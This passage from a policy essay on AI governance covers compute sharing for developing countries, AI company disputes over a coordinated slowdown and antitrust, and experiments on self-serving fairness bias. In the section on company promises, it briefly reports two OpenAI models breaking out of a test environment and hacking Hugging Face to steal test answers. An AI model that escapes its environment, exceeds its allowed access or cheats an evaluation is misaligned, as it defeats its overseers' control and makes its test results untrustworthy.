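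Members of a compute pool would also have to agree on how to divide the computing hours and which country hosts the chips. Gitau ranks Nigeria highest in Africa for compute demand, but its power supply and institutions make it a difficult place to invest. Its neighbours could reasonably want the data centre somewhere with steadier electricity, while Nigeria could demand most of the hours because it has the most users. A pool would therefore face, on a smaller scale, the same disputes that a worldwide agreement has to settle.

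### Why promises of access are hard to trust

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest and most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible security problem. Anthropic took the models offline but said it did not think the concern warranted this step, according to the American radio station WGAU. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reported that the models returned on 1 July.

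Customers abroad went 19 days without the two models. A company in Nairobi that had built a service on Fable 5 would have had to switch to a weaker model or shut the service down, even if it had paid its bills and broken no rules. Kenya's government had no part in the decision. American allies got no special treatment. At a G7 summit the following week, a reporter asked French President Emmanuel Macron whether France and others had asked Trump to permit access, and Macron publicly urged the United States to share its most advanced AI, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

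The short interruption showed that Anthropic cannot guarantee access on its own, because the US government can overrule it. A government may have good reasons to withdraw a dangerous model. But one US administration also cannot easily bind the next. For example, a new president withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule's caps on chip imports after only four months.

The risk of losing access is worse when a country has to give up something permanent in return. Suppose a country grants a mining concession that it values at 12 units and receives access worth 3 units a year for ten years. If it could rely on the promise, it would get 30 units for 12. But if there is a one-in-four chance each year, starting with the first, that someone will cut off access for good, the country can expect less than three years of access, worth about 8.5 units, so it should refuse. Both sides then miss out on a deal that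 would have benefited them, because neither the company nor its government can make the promise believable. The same commitment problem arises between a leader and a rising follower.

Physical chips and downloaded models are safer forms of access because nobody can easily take them back. That makes the regional pools more attractive than a discount on a chatbot, though a pool run by a foreign firm could leave its members with less control than they expect. If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a pool that never expands will have a share of the total about 36 times smaller after three years. Its members would then need new chips, and therefore another promise to supply them.

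Money for these plans is also uncertain. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI capacity-building, and more than 20 countries have nominated centres for a related training network, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). But IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* reports that the UN has so far studied voluntary ways to finance such work. A donor can stop a voluntary contribution whenever its politics change, a risk familiar to governments that waited for vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

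### Would wider access spread dangerous capabilities?

Critics of wider access fear that it would give more people dangerous abilities. A model that helps a clinic in Malawi could also help a criminal there write malicious software, and a country with few security specialists would struggle to catch them.

How serious this is depends on the kind of access. When people use a model over the internet, its developer can watch for misuse and block an account. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and nobody can recall it. A few thousand chips would be enough for useful research, but leading developers train frontier models on clusters of more than 100,000, so a regional pool on the scale of Gitau's estimate would not create a new frontier developer. Someone could still use the pool to run a downloaded model without safeguards, but they could already do that with chips rented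 elsewhere.

Withholding access can also leave people less safe. If Barbados were refused a strong model, a criminal in another country could still use one against a Barbadian bank, but the bank could not use it to find its security flaws first. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, said at Bridgetown that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. Microsoft would profit from that spread, but this does not weaken the argument about defence.

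The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "responsible openness", including open licences with safeguards. Such licences would help with honest users but offer little protection against someone who intends to break the law, so the most dangerous capabilities probably have to stay on machines the developer controls.

Better safeguards would still leave a conflict, because a developer wants to be able to cut off access to stop misuse, while a developing country distrusts access that someone else can cut off. Mottley's switch would let Barbados disconnect itself but would not stop the United States from disconnecting Barbados. An agreement could at least set out who may suspend access, on what grounds and for how long, a protection that Anthropic's foreign customers lacked in June 2026.

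### What developing countries can bargain with

States without frontier AI control some things that AI companies want, but most of these give them leverage only if many countries act together. They otherwise appear to have little to offer, so Nash's bargaining theory would predict poor terms for them. The United States, for example, would lose hardly anything if talks with Barbados failed.

Developing countries can use access to their markets as leverage. At Bridgetown, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call to get access to markets. OpenAI could ignore such a demand from Barbados but not from India, which Altman described in 2025 as the company's second-largest market. Southeast Asian countries, with nearly 700 million people, could also bargain as a group. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* cites their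 AI Safety Network as an example of how smaller states can pool resources and use their markets. But a country that shuts out a model loses the access it was asking for, so the threat to do so is most credible where a Chinese or open alternative is nearly as good.

Minerals give a few countries more direct power. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines well over half the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled within the year. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so a new ban would hurt carmakers long before OpenAI. It would also cost Congo revenue it badly needs.

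Companies also need electricity and places to build. The Gulf states can offer both quickly. A host government could make a data centre's permit conditional on reserving a fixed share of its compute for local users. This would protect local access better than a promise made in Washington, because the machines are on the host's territory. However, a company that dislikes the terms can usually find another country willing to offer a tax break, and very poor countries with unreliable power can't compete at all.

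Developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to help create the Dialogue, but their votes cannot force the United States to hand over chips. A proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" would link existing AI initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) similarly argues that this proposal cannot counter American and Chinese technological dominance, but can strengthen countries' collective position.

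Developing countries' consent could become much more valuable if the leading states agree to slow down. An AI company trying to escape the limits might move to a country outside the agreement, much as companies move profits to tax havens. Today few developing countries could host a frontier project, which is why the United States and China can largely ignore them. As chips spread and training methods improve, more will be able to, and the Gulf states probably could already. The leading states would then need those governments to inspect data centres and turn some investors away. A government that gives up this investment can ask for compute in return, and stop cooperating if it doesn't arrive.

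## The dispute among AI companies over who slows down

Any limit that governments agree on would fall mainly on a few companies, which disagree about how to share the burden. On 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower AI development, but they did not settle how much each company would slow down. That is hard to decide because the same rule can help one company and ruin another.

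### Equal rules with unequal effects

A uniform pause protects whichever company is ahead. Suppose Anthropic has the best model on the market and a challenger is two months from releasing a better one. If every company stops training for six months, Anthropic stays ahead for eight months instead of two and keeps customers who would otherwise have switched.

A ceiling on capability does the opposite. A law against training any model stronger than today's best would at first stop only Anthropic, while the challengers could keep going until they caught up.

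In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is reassuring for companies in the lead, but to those behind it sounds like a promise to keep the current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently ahead in the race it proposes to slow.

Safety costs that don't depend on a company's size weigh most on small firms. Suppose testing and a team of resident evaluators cost $50 million a year at any company. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, while a company with revenue of $500 million would pay 10%.

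Limits on releasing weights are the most one-sided. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Open-weight developers publish theirs. If a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic could comply by switching off its servers, but an open-weight developer could not comply once people had downloaded its model.

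A company can therefore want slower development and still oppose the specific slowdown being proposed. Outsiders also have trouble telling sincere support from self-interest, because a leading company would favour a uniform pause whether it feared AI or its competitors.

### What the companies promised and did

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

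The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious competitors would gain ground. A request for tools was also easy for rivals to sign together, since it burdened none of them more than the others.

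OpenAI briefly slowed down on its own. Kahn reports that it paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack, and that in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added security controls.

The endorsements of 12 September came within nine hours of Amodei's essay, which he published at 10 a.m. in Washington (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through, and those details include everything the companies would have to bargain over.

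The most concrete promise was to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with offices, badges and laptops at the company they monitor. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its competitors did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they do not slow it down.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead,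 sound optimistic and police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

In November, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The company had also adopted its 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. But he was still proposing an industry-wide speed limit as a principle for future legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken only steps that a company could take alone, deciding for itself how much to give up.

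### Gomez and the rules of a few companies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, published his objections in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should draft them, who else should have a say, and whom they would serve. He argues that a few dominant Silicon Valley companies are using fear to win the right to write safety standards for the whole world and decide how fast the technology moves, which he calls a cartel.

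Gomez supports the charge with two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission named three firms whose bond ratings it would accept, without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules after arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

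Gomez compares embedded evaluators to credit rating agencies, while Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gomez's comparison is closer for now, and it is a useful warning. Banks do not choose their supervisors, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose them, much as bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A law could change that by requiring published criteria for evaluators and taking the choice away from the companies.

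Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises, so he has a commercial reason to resist their rules. But Cohere's later conduct fits his claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to the safeguards. In November, Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed the French-led Paris Call, which supports independent evaluation.

### Sacks on centralisation

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. In August he said a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices known for their queues for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. According to Sacks, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks thinks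 it is "too powerful to centralize".

Sacks and Gomez both oppose rules that suit the leading companies, but they disagree on the alternative. Gomez wants evidence-based standards written by more participants. Sacks wants to avoid a regulator, and after the White House accord he praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" themselves, an approach close to the self-regulation Gomez objects to.

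On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their real motive. This is a poor test of sincerity, because a company that truly fears AI might still refuse to slow down alone if it expected less careful rivals to carry on. Refusing to make smaller sacrifices would be some evidence of insincerity, since a leading company can make those even if nobody follows.

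### The case for open weights

Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", another group of companies had published a letter in defence of open-weight models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the letter began with 25 signers, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, and had 235 by early August. OpenAI joined late. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the one major company that had not signed. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst gave a political reason for signing. He said that people who use the technology should control it, because otherwise it becomes "another piece of tech oligarchy control".

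The letter's signers argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since they too can be breached and misused. The attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, because the models involved were closed. But the aftermath supports the other side, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that took part, which it could not have done if strangers had held copies.

Open-weight developers also worry about rules that leave them out. In early August, the White House and leading companies agreed on an unpublished, voluntary scheme under which the government can examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the scheme, and that it appears to omit open-weight models. Being left out could help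 companies that are trying to catch up, because they would face fewer delays, but it could hurt them if banks and hospitals came to prefer models that looked "government-approved".

### Amodei's answer to the smaller companies

Amodei had already defended Anthropic's approach to regulation in August, in response to Gavin Baker, an investor who had criticised the company on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending falls below a threshold, or cover only the most capable models. In the example above, a revenue threshold of $1 billion would eliminate the smaller company's $50 million bill.

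Exemptions address the complaint about costs well, but they address safety less well, because a small company might train a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by distilling someone else's. They also don't help a large company that publishes its weights. On open-weight models, Amodei said only that he wanted "rules of the road" that leave room for them while addressing their particular risks, which could mean anything from a warning label to a ban on publishing the strongest models.

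He also disputes that open weights would prevent centralisation. Training and running a powerful model takes a lot of compute whether or not its weights are public, so the owners of data centres keep much of the power. That is true, but a hospital running a downloaded model on rented chips can at least change cloud providers without losing the model.

None of this gives Gomez a say in writing the rules. A company that is exempt from a rule today can grow enough in three years to be bound by it, even though its larger competitors wrote it.

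### Why the companies can't simply bargain

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly is an obvious target. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public, refusing to accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

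In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told the US antitrust agencies that they should ask whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. By that standard, a shared method for testing models would be fairly easy to defend, but a shared limit on the pace of AI development would be much harder.

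Antitrust law makes it harder to divide the burden of slowing down fairly. To work out who should give up what, OpenAI and Google would have to tell each other when their next models were due, how much compute they planned to use and what a delay would cost. Competitors who exchange such plans risk a lawsuit. Side payments would be even riskier, because if Anthropic compensated a challenger for holding back a better model, it would appear to be paying a competitor not to compete. So the companies have to rely on public statements and on steps each takes alone, which makes it hard for one company to accept a larger sacrifice in exchange for a different sacrifice by another.

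Amodei wrote in his September essay that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety, though he welcomed a federal framework. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

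Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public remarks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' praise as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

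Lehane's statement is probably their best evidence, since it describes actual contact between competitors. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing on speed, and an executive who agrees with an essay has not clearly promised to do anything. Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to say less in public. Cohere and other outsiders would then know less about what the leading companies were planning.

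Critics of a waiver think the companies want it for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Amodei uses the word "narrow" to answer such suspicions, but a waiver limited to security incidents and testing methods, though fairly safe, would not let companies negotiate over pace. A waiver that did would have to cover release dates and plans for new products, where consumers most need competition.

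Legislation avoids the problem because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei's November proposals take this approach. The argument over burdens would then move to Congress, where lobbyists would fight over thresholds and exemptions. Lobbying favours companies with money and connections, but smaller firms could at least read the bill, unlike the August framework, which most of them could not read.

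### How company disputes reach talks between states

Governments have stakes in their home companies and tend to argue for them. Canada and Germany formed a technology alliance early in 2026, and in April Cohere announced it would buy the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal valuing the combined firm at about $20 billion (Fortune, 2026). Both governments now have a reason to resist a safety rule that a company of Cohere's size could not afford. After the G7 discussions in June, Gomez said leaders and executives largely agreed that democracies should coordinate on standards. He and Amodei could both support that statement because it leaves open whose standards democracies would use.

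All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. If their auditing methods became the basis for an international agreement, Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France and Alibaba in China would have to meet requirements they had no part in negotiating. Even without a treaty, foreign companies that sell to American customers might have to meet those requirements. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) described Gomez as objecting to control by a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley". Put that way, his objection resembles the developing countries' complaint about being rule-takers, although Canada is a rich G7 country.

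An American waiver would not solve the legal problem abroad. The European Union has its own ban on cartels, which applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect its market. Anthropic and Google could therefore have US permission to discuss a slowdown and still face an EU investigation. European officials could use their power to investigate to demand a part in the talks.

Companies can also block a deal that would benefit their own country. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators have to satisfy both the foreign government and the groups at home whose consent they need. In the 16-unit example, an equal split of the gain leaves the leading state 4 units better off than racing. Suppose the public gains 6 units and one powerful company loses 2, which gives that net gain of 4. If the company can persuade legislators to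 reject the treaty, the country loses all 4 units. The government could prevent this by giving the company 2 units' worth of contracts or tax relief, which would still leave the public 4 units ahead. A government can make such payments openly, while competitors can't safely make them to each other.

Open weights would be even harder to negotiate, because the companies' interests do not follow national borders. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Cohere all publish weights. If American negotiators asked China to keep its strongest models private, they would probably face opposition at home from many of the 235 companies that signed the July letter. The negotiators could leave open models out of the agreement, as the White House framework apparently does. A speed limit would then hold back Anthropic while Alibaba carried on, and Anthropic would have good reason to ask the US government not to sign.

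## Whether fairness is the obstacle or a cover for power and distrust

Governments and companies tend to defend whichever principle of fairness would help them most. They may sincerely believe in these principles and refuse deals that violate them, even when accepting would leave them better off. Or they may use the principles only to make their interests sound better, while talks fail for other reasons. Negotiators need to know which it is, because a better formula for dividing compute could settle a sincere dispute about fairness but would do little otherwise.

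### Two explanations for the same failure

The fairness explanation is that parties turn down deals they would gain from because the terms seem unfair to them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Many players refuse a small share. Governments have more reasons to refuse than these players do, because voters may punish leaders for accepting a humiliating treaty, and a state that accepts an unfair rule may have to live with it for decades. Governments would also gain little by appealing to fairness if nobody cared about it.

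According to the interest explanation, governments pursue security, money and power, and look for a principle to justify them afterwards. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) begins with the writer Landor's remark that "we talk on principle but we act on interest". On this view, an AI agreement could fail even if everyone accepted the shares, because governments could not see whether others were keeping their promises and might expect them to cheat. A government might also doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify any sacrifice, and then no division of the burden would persuade it.

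It is hard to tell whether fairness is the obstacle or a cover because interests can shape sincere beliefs about what is fair. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment in which psychologists told some people that they had worked ten hours at a task while someone else had worked seven, and told others the reverse. The seven-hour worker earned $25. People told they had worked ten hours thought they deserved $35.24 on average, which is close to equal pay per hour. Those told they had worked seven thought the other person should get $30.29, about halfway between equal hourly pay and equal total pay.

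Because of this self-serving bias, a government's principles can match its interests perfectly without the government being dishonest.

### Bargainers who knew their side too early

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested whether this bias can make talks fail. They gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both knew that they had the same testimony, and that a judge had read it and set an award that would apply if they could not settle.

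Each pair had 30 minutes and exchanged sealed bids every five minutes. Each failed round cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000. The real stakes were much smaller, because $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in cash, as the economist Autor (2006) explains in his lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*.

The judge had awarded $30,560, so if a pair never settled, after fees the motorcyclist would end up with about $5,600 and the driver would lose about $55,600. An immediate settlement anywhere between those figures would have left both better off.

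Some participants learned their role before reading the testimony. The others read it first, guessed the judge's award, wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement, and only then learned which side they were on. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Since the two groups differed only in when they learned their roles, learning them early must have caused most of the failures. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) later repeated the experiment on computers and got largely similar results.

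In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the same case for points towards their course grades. In 23 of the pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier research, just telling people about the bias had not helped, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were not.

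These results support the fairness explanation less directly than they seem to. In the 1997 experiment, in pairs that failed to settle, the motorcyclist expected the judge to award $41,800 more, on average, than the driver did. Settling would have saved a pair $50,000 in fees on the first bid but only $40,000 on the second. From the second bid on, the saving was smaller than the gap in expectations, so a typical failing pair could no longer find a settlement that both sides expected to be better than going to the judge. These pairs may have failed because each side was too optimistic about the judge's award, rather than because either felt insulted by an unfair offer.

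No judge will impose an award if talks on AI fail, so the closest equivalent to predicting an award is predicting who would win the race. If the American government expects to stay ahead and the Chinese government expects to catch up, each may overestimate what it would get without a deal. Talks could then fail even if both governments were honest, wanted only their own advantage and could reliably check compliance.

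Experienced negotiators also seem to be biased. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were relevant comparisons for their talks. The researchers found evidence of self-serving bias in the answers. But as Autor notes, this was not an experiment, and the two sides might have chosen their answers for tactical reasons.

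### Americans and Chinese divide a climate bill

In an experiment published in 2011, 332 American students at Carnegie Mellon University and 292 Chinese students at Renmin University decided how their two countries should split the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The total cost was 1% of the countries' combined economic output. Each student moved a slider until the division looked fair, while a graph showed how it would affect income per person in both countries.

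The researchers randomly gave each student one of three versions of the problem. The first named the United States and China. The second called them Country A and Country B and described a different environmental problem, and the third was about two neighbouring farmers. The economic figures were the same in all three.

| Share of the cost for China, or for "Country B" | American students | Chinese students |
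|---|---|---|
| Countries named | 41.7% | 26.3% |
| Countries disguised | 33.9% | 33.6% |

The American and Chinese students disagreed by about 15 percentage points when they knew which country was theirs and by almost nothing when they did not. This is strong evidence against the view that Americans and Chinese have different basic ideas of fairness, at least for this kind of problem. When the countries were disguised, the students' answers were also close to the midpoint between the answers the two groups gave when they knew their country, so each group had moved about the same distance in its own country's favour.

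However, hiding the names also removed facts that may matter morally. A Chinese student who knew the problem was climate change could point out that the United States had burned coal and oil on a large scale for much longer, and an American could reply that China now emits more. Both facts are relevant, so some of the disagreement may have come from knowledge rather than bias. But if knowledge alone had changed the students' answers, both groups should have shifted in the same direction. At Carnegie Mellon, 31 foreign students who also knew which countries were involved gave China 33.2% of the cost, almost the same share as in the answers given with the names hidden. That group is so small that the result is suggestive at best.

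The students did not have to negotiate, and each received a fixed payment whatever they chose. The experiment therefore shows that national loyalty changes what people call fair, but it does not show that they would give up anything to defend that view.

### What climate officials thought of each other

Lange and colleagues surveyed people who worked on climate policy. In 2004 they emailed about 1,500 people whose addresses they had found in UN documents, and 230 replied. The survey described four rules for sharing the effort of cutting emissions:

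- equal emission allowances per person;
- equal percentage cuts, which closely resemble historical shares;
- costs in proportion to emissions, known as "polluter pays";
- costs in proportion to national income, known as "ability to pay".

Respondents said how strongly they expected the European Union, Russia, the United States and the developing countries' bloc, which included China, to support each rule. The researchers compared the answers with projections of what each rule would cost each party in 2020.

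The more a rule would cost the European Union, Russia or the United States, the less respondents generally expected that party to support it. 78% expected the EU to strongly support "polluter pays", its cheapest rule. But only 30% expected strong American support for "ability to pay", even though it would have been the cheapest rule for the United States. There was no clear link between costs and expected support for the developing countries, perhaps because the bloc was so varied.

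These results fit the interest explanation well, but they don't rule out sincere bias, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. The survey also measured what people expected each party to support, not what its government privately believed. Respondents who already thought countries were selfish may have worked out which rule was cheapest for a country and assumed that the country would back it.

The answers about motives may be more useful. Among respondents from the European Union, 97% thought that material self-interest was an important reason for the developing countries' position, compared with 75% of respondents from developing countries. For the EU's position, the figures were 52% among EU respondents and 71% among those from developing countries. Each group was less likely than the other to attribute its own side's position to self-interest.

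A sincere appeal to fairness may sound like a tactic to the other side. Even if Chinese officials really believe in an equal right to develop AI, American officials may dismiss the claim as an excuse for catching up. Chinese officials may likewise see American concerns about safety as an excuse for staying ahead.

### Rich and poor players facing the same disaster

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, put 240 students into groups of six. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50% chance that everyone in the group would lose all their remaining money.

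A computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In some groups it took €6 from each player. In others it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, leaving the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" players with €40. In some groups, players could also announce twice how much they planned to pay, but these pledges were not binding.

| Groups that reached the target | Equal players | Rich and poor players |
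|---|---|---|
| Without pledges | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made success harder, since five of the ten groups without it succeeded, compared with two of the ten with it. But with so few groups, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 17% of the time even if inequality had no effect. Two similar experiments found no significant effect of inequality.

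The game also involved a dispute over fair shares. If all six players had paid €2 in each remaining round, the rich would have finished with €26 each and the poor with €14. If everyone had instead stopped paying and taken the gamble, the rich would have averaged €20 and the poor €14. Equal payments would therefore have given the rich all the gain from cooperating. If the rich had paid enough to make up for the first three rounds, everyone would have finished with €20, and the poor would have had all the gain.

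Poor players who refused to pay as much as the rich were not necessarily giving up money for the sake of fairness, because equal payments offered them no gain on average. In successful groups, rich and poor players each paid about €20 over the whole game. This left the rich with about €20 for certain, which was no better on average than paying nothing and taking an even chance of €40 or nothing. Some of them may have wanted to be fair, while others may simply have preferred to avoid the risk.

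The students' opinions also showed a self-serving bias. After the game, 90% of the poor players agreed that the rich should have paid more during the active rounds, but only 62% of the rich did. Among the rich, 75% of those in successful groups agreed, against 53% in failed ones. Success may have influenced these answers, so the players' earlier behaviour is better evidence. Rich players in groups that went on to succeed paid €3.17 on average in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed.

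### From students to states

All three experiments show that the conditions they tested can affect negotiators. The researchers randomly chose who learned their role early, saw the countries' names or started with less money, so they could separate the effects of these conditions from the many other differences between negotiators more cleanly than any history of real treaties can.

The experiments can't show how large the effects would be between governments. A driver who failed to settle lost about $5.60 in cash, which is little to give up for a principle. When economists ran the ultimatum game in Indian villages with sums worth many months' wages, people almost never refused a low offer. If states behave similarly, fairness should matter less as the danger from AI grows.

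States also take longer to decide than students, have advisers who can point out weak arguments, and meet the same opponents repeatedly. But a foreign ministry employs many people to argue for one country, and they all know from their first day which side they are on, like the students who learned their role before reading the case. A government could ask its officials to list the weaknesses of its own position, as the business students did, but the list might leak.

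Another difference is that the students could count on the rules. Players in the climate game saw every payment, nobody could secretly take money back, and the computer paid out exactly as promised. These experiments removed the problems of verification and enforcement to study other things, so they provide no evidence on whether those problems matter more than fairness.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

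The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, so their meetings offer a more direct test. They first met in Beijing in May and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The White House described the wider relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". Both governments also claimed to have achieved stability, but Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it.

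In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold the next session of the dialogue by November and to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which both governments confirmed (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

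Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release (Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition". The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

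| Item | What it would divide | Could the other side check it? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Almost nothing | Yes, by attending | Agreed |
| Incident channel | Little, until the two sides define an incident | Only in part | Agreed |
| Humans in military decisions | Little | Hardly at all | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way | Money and jobs | Yes, at the border | Not final |
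| China's access to the best chips | Compute | Partly, despite smuggling | Tighter American limits |
| Speed limit or cap on compute | Compute and military advantage | Only with inspectors | No known offer |

The agreed items left the two governments little to divide. Neither government gave up any chips or promised to delay a model. The fairness explanation predicts agreement on such items because there were no large shares to quarrel over. But the interest explanation predicts it too, because none of the items required inspectors or put an honest side at great risk if the other cheated. The agreements therefore can't show which explanation is correct.

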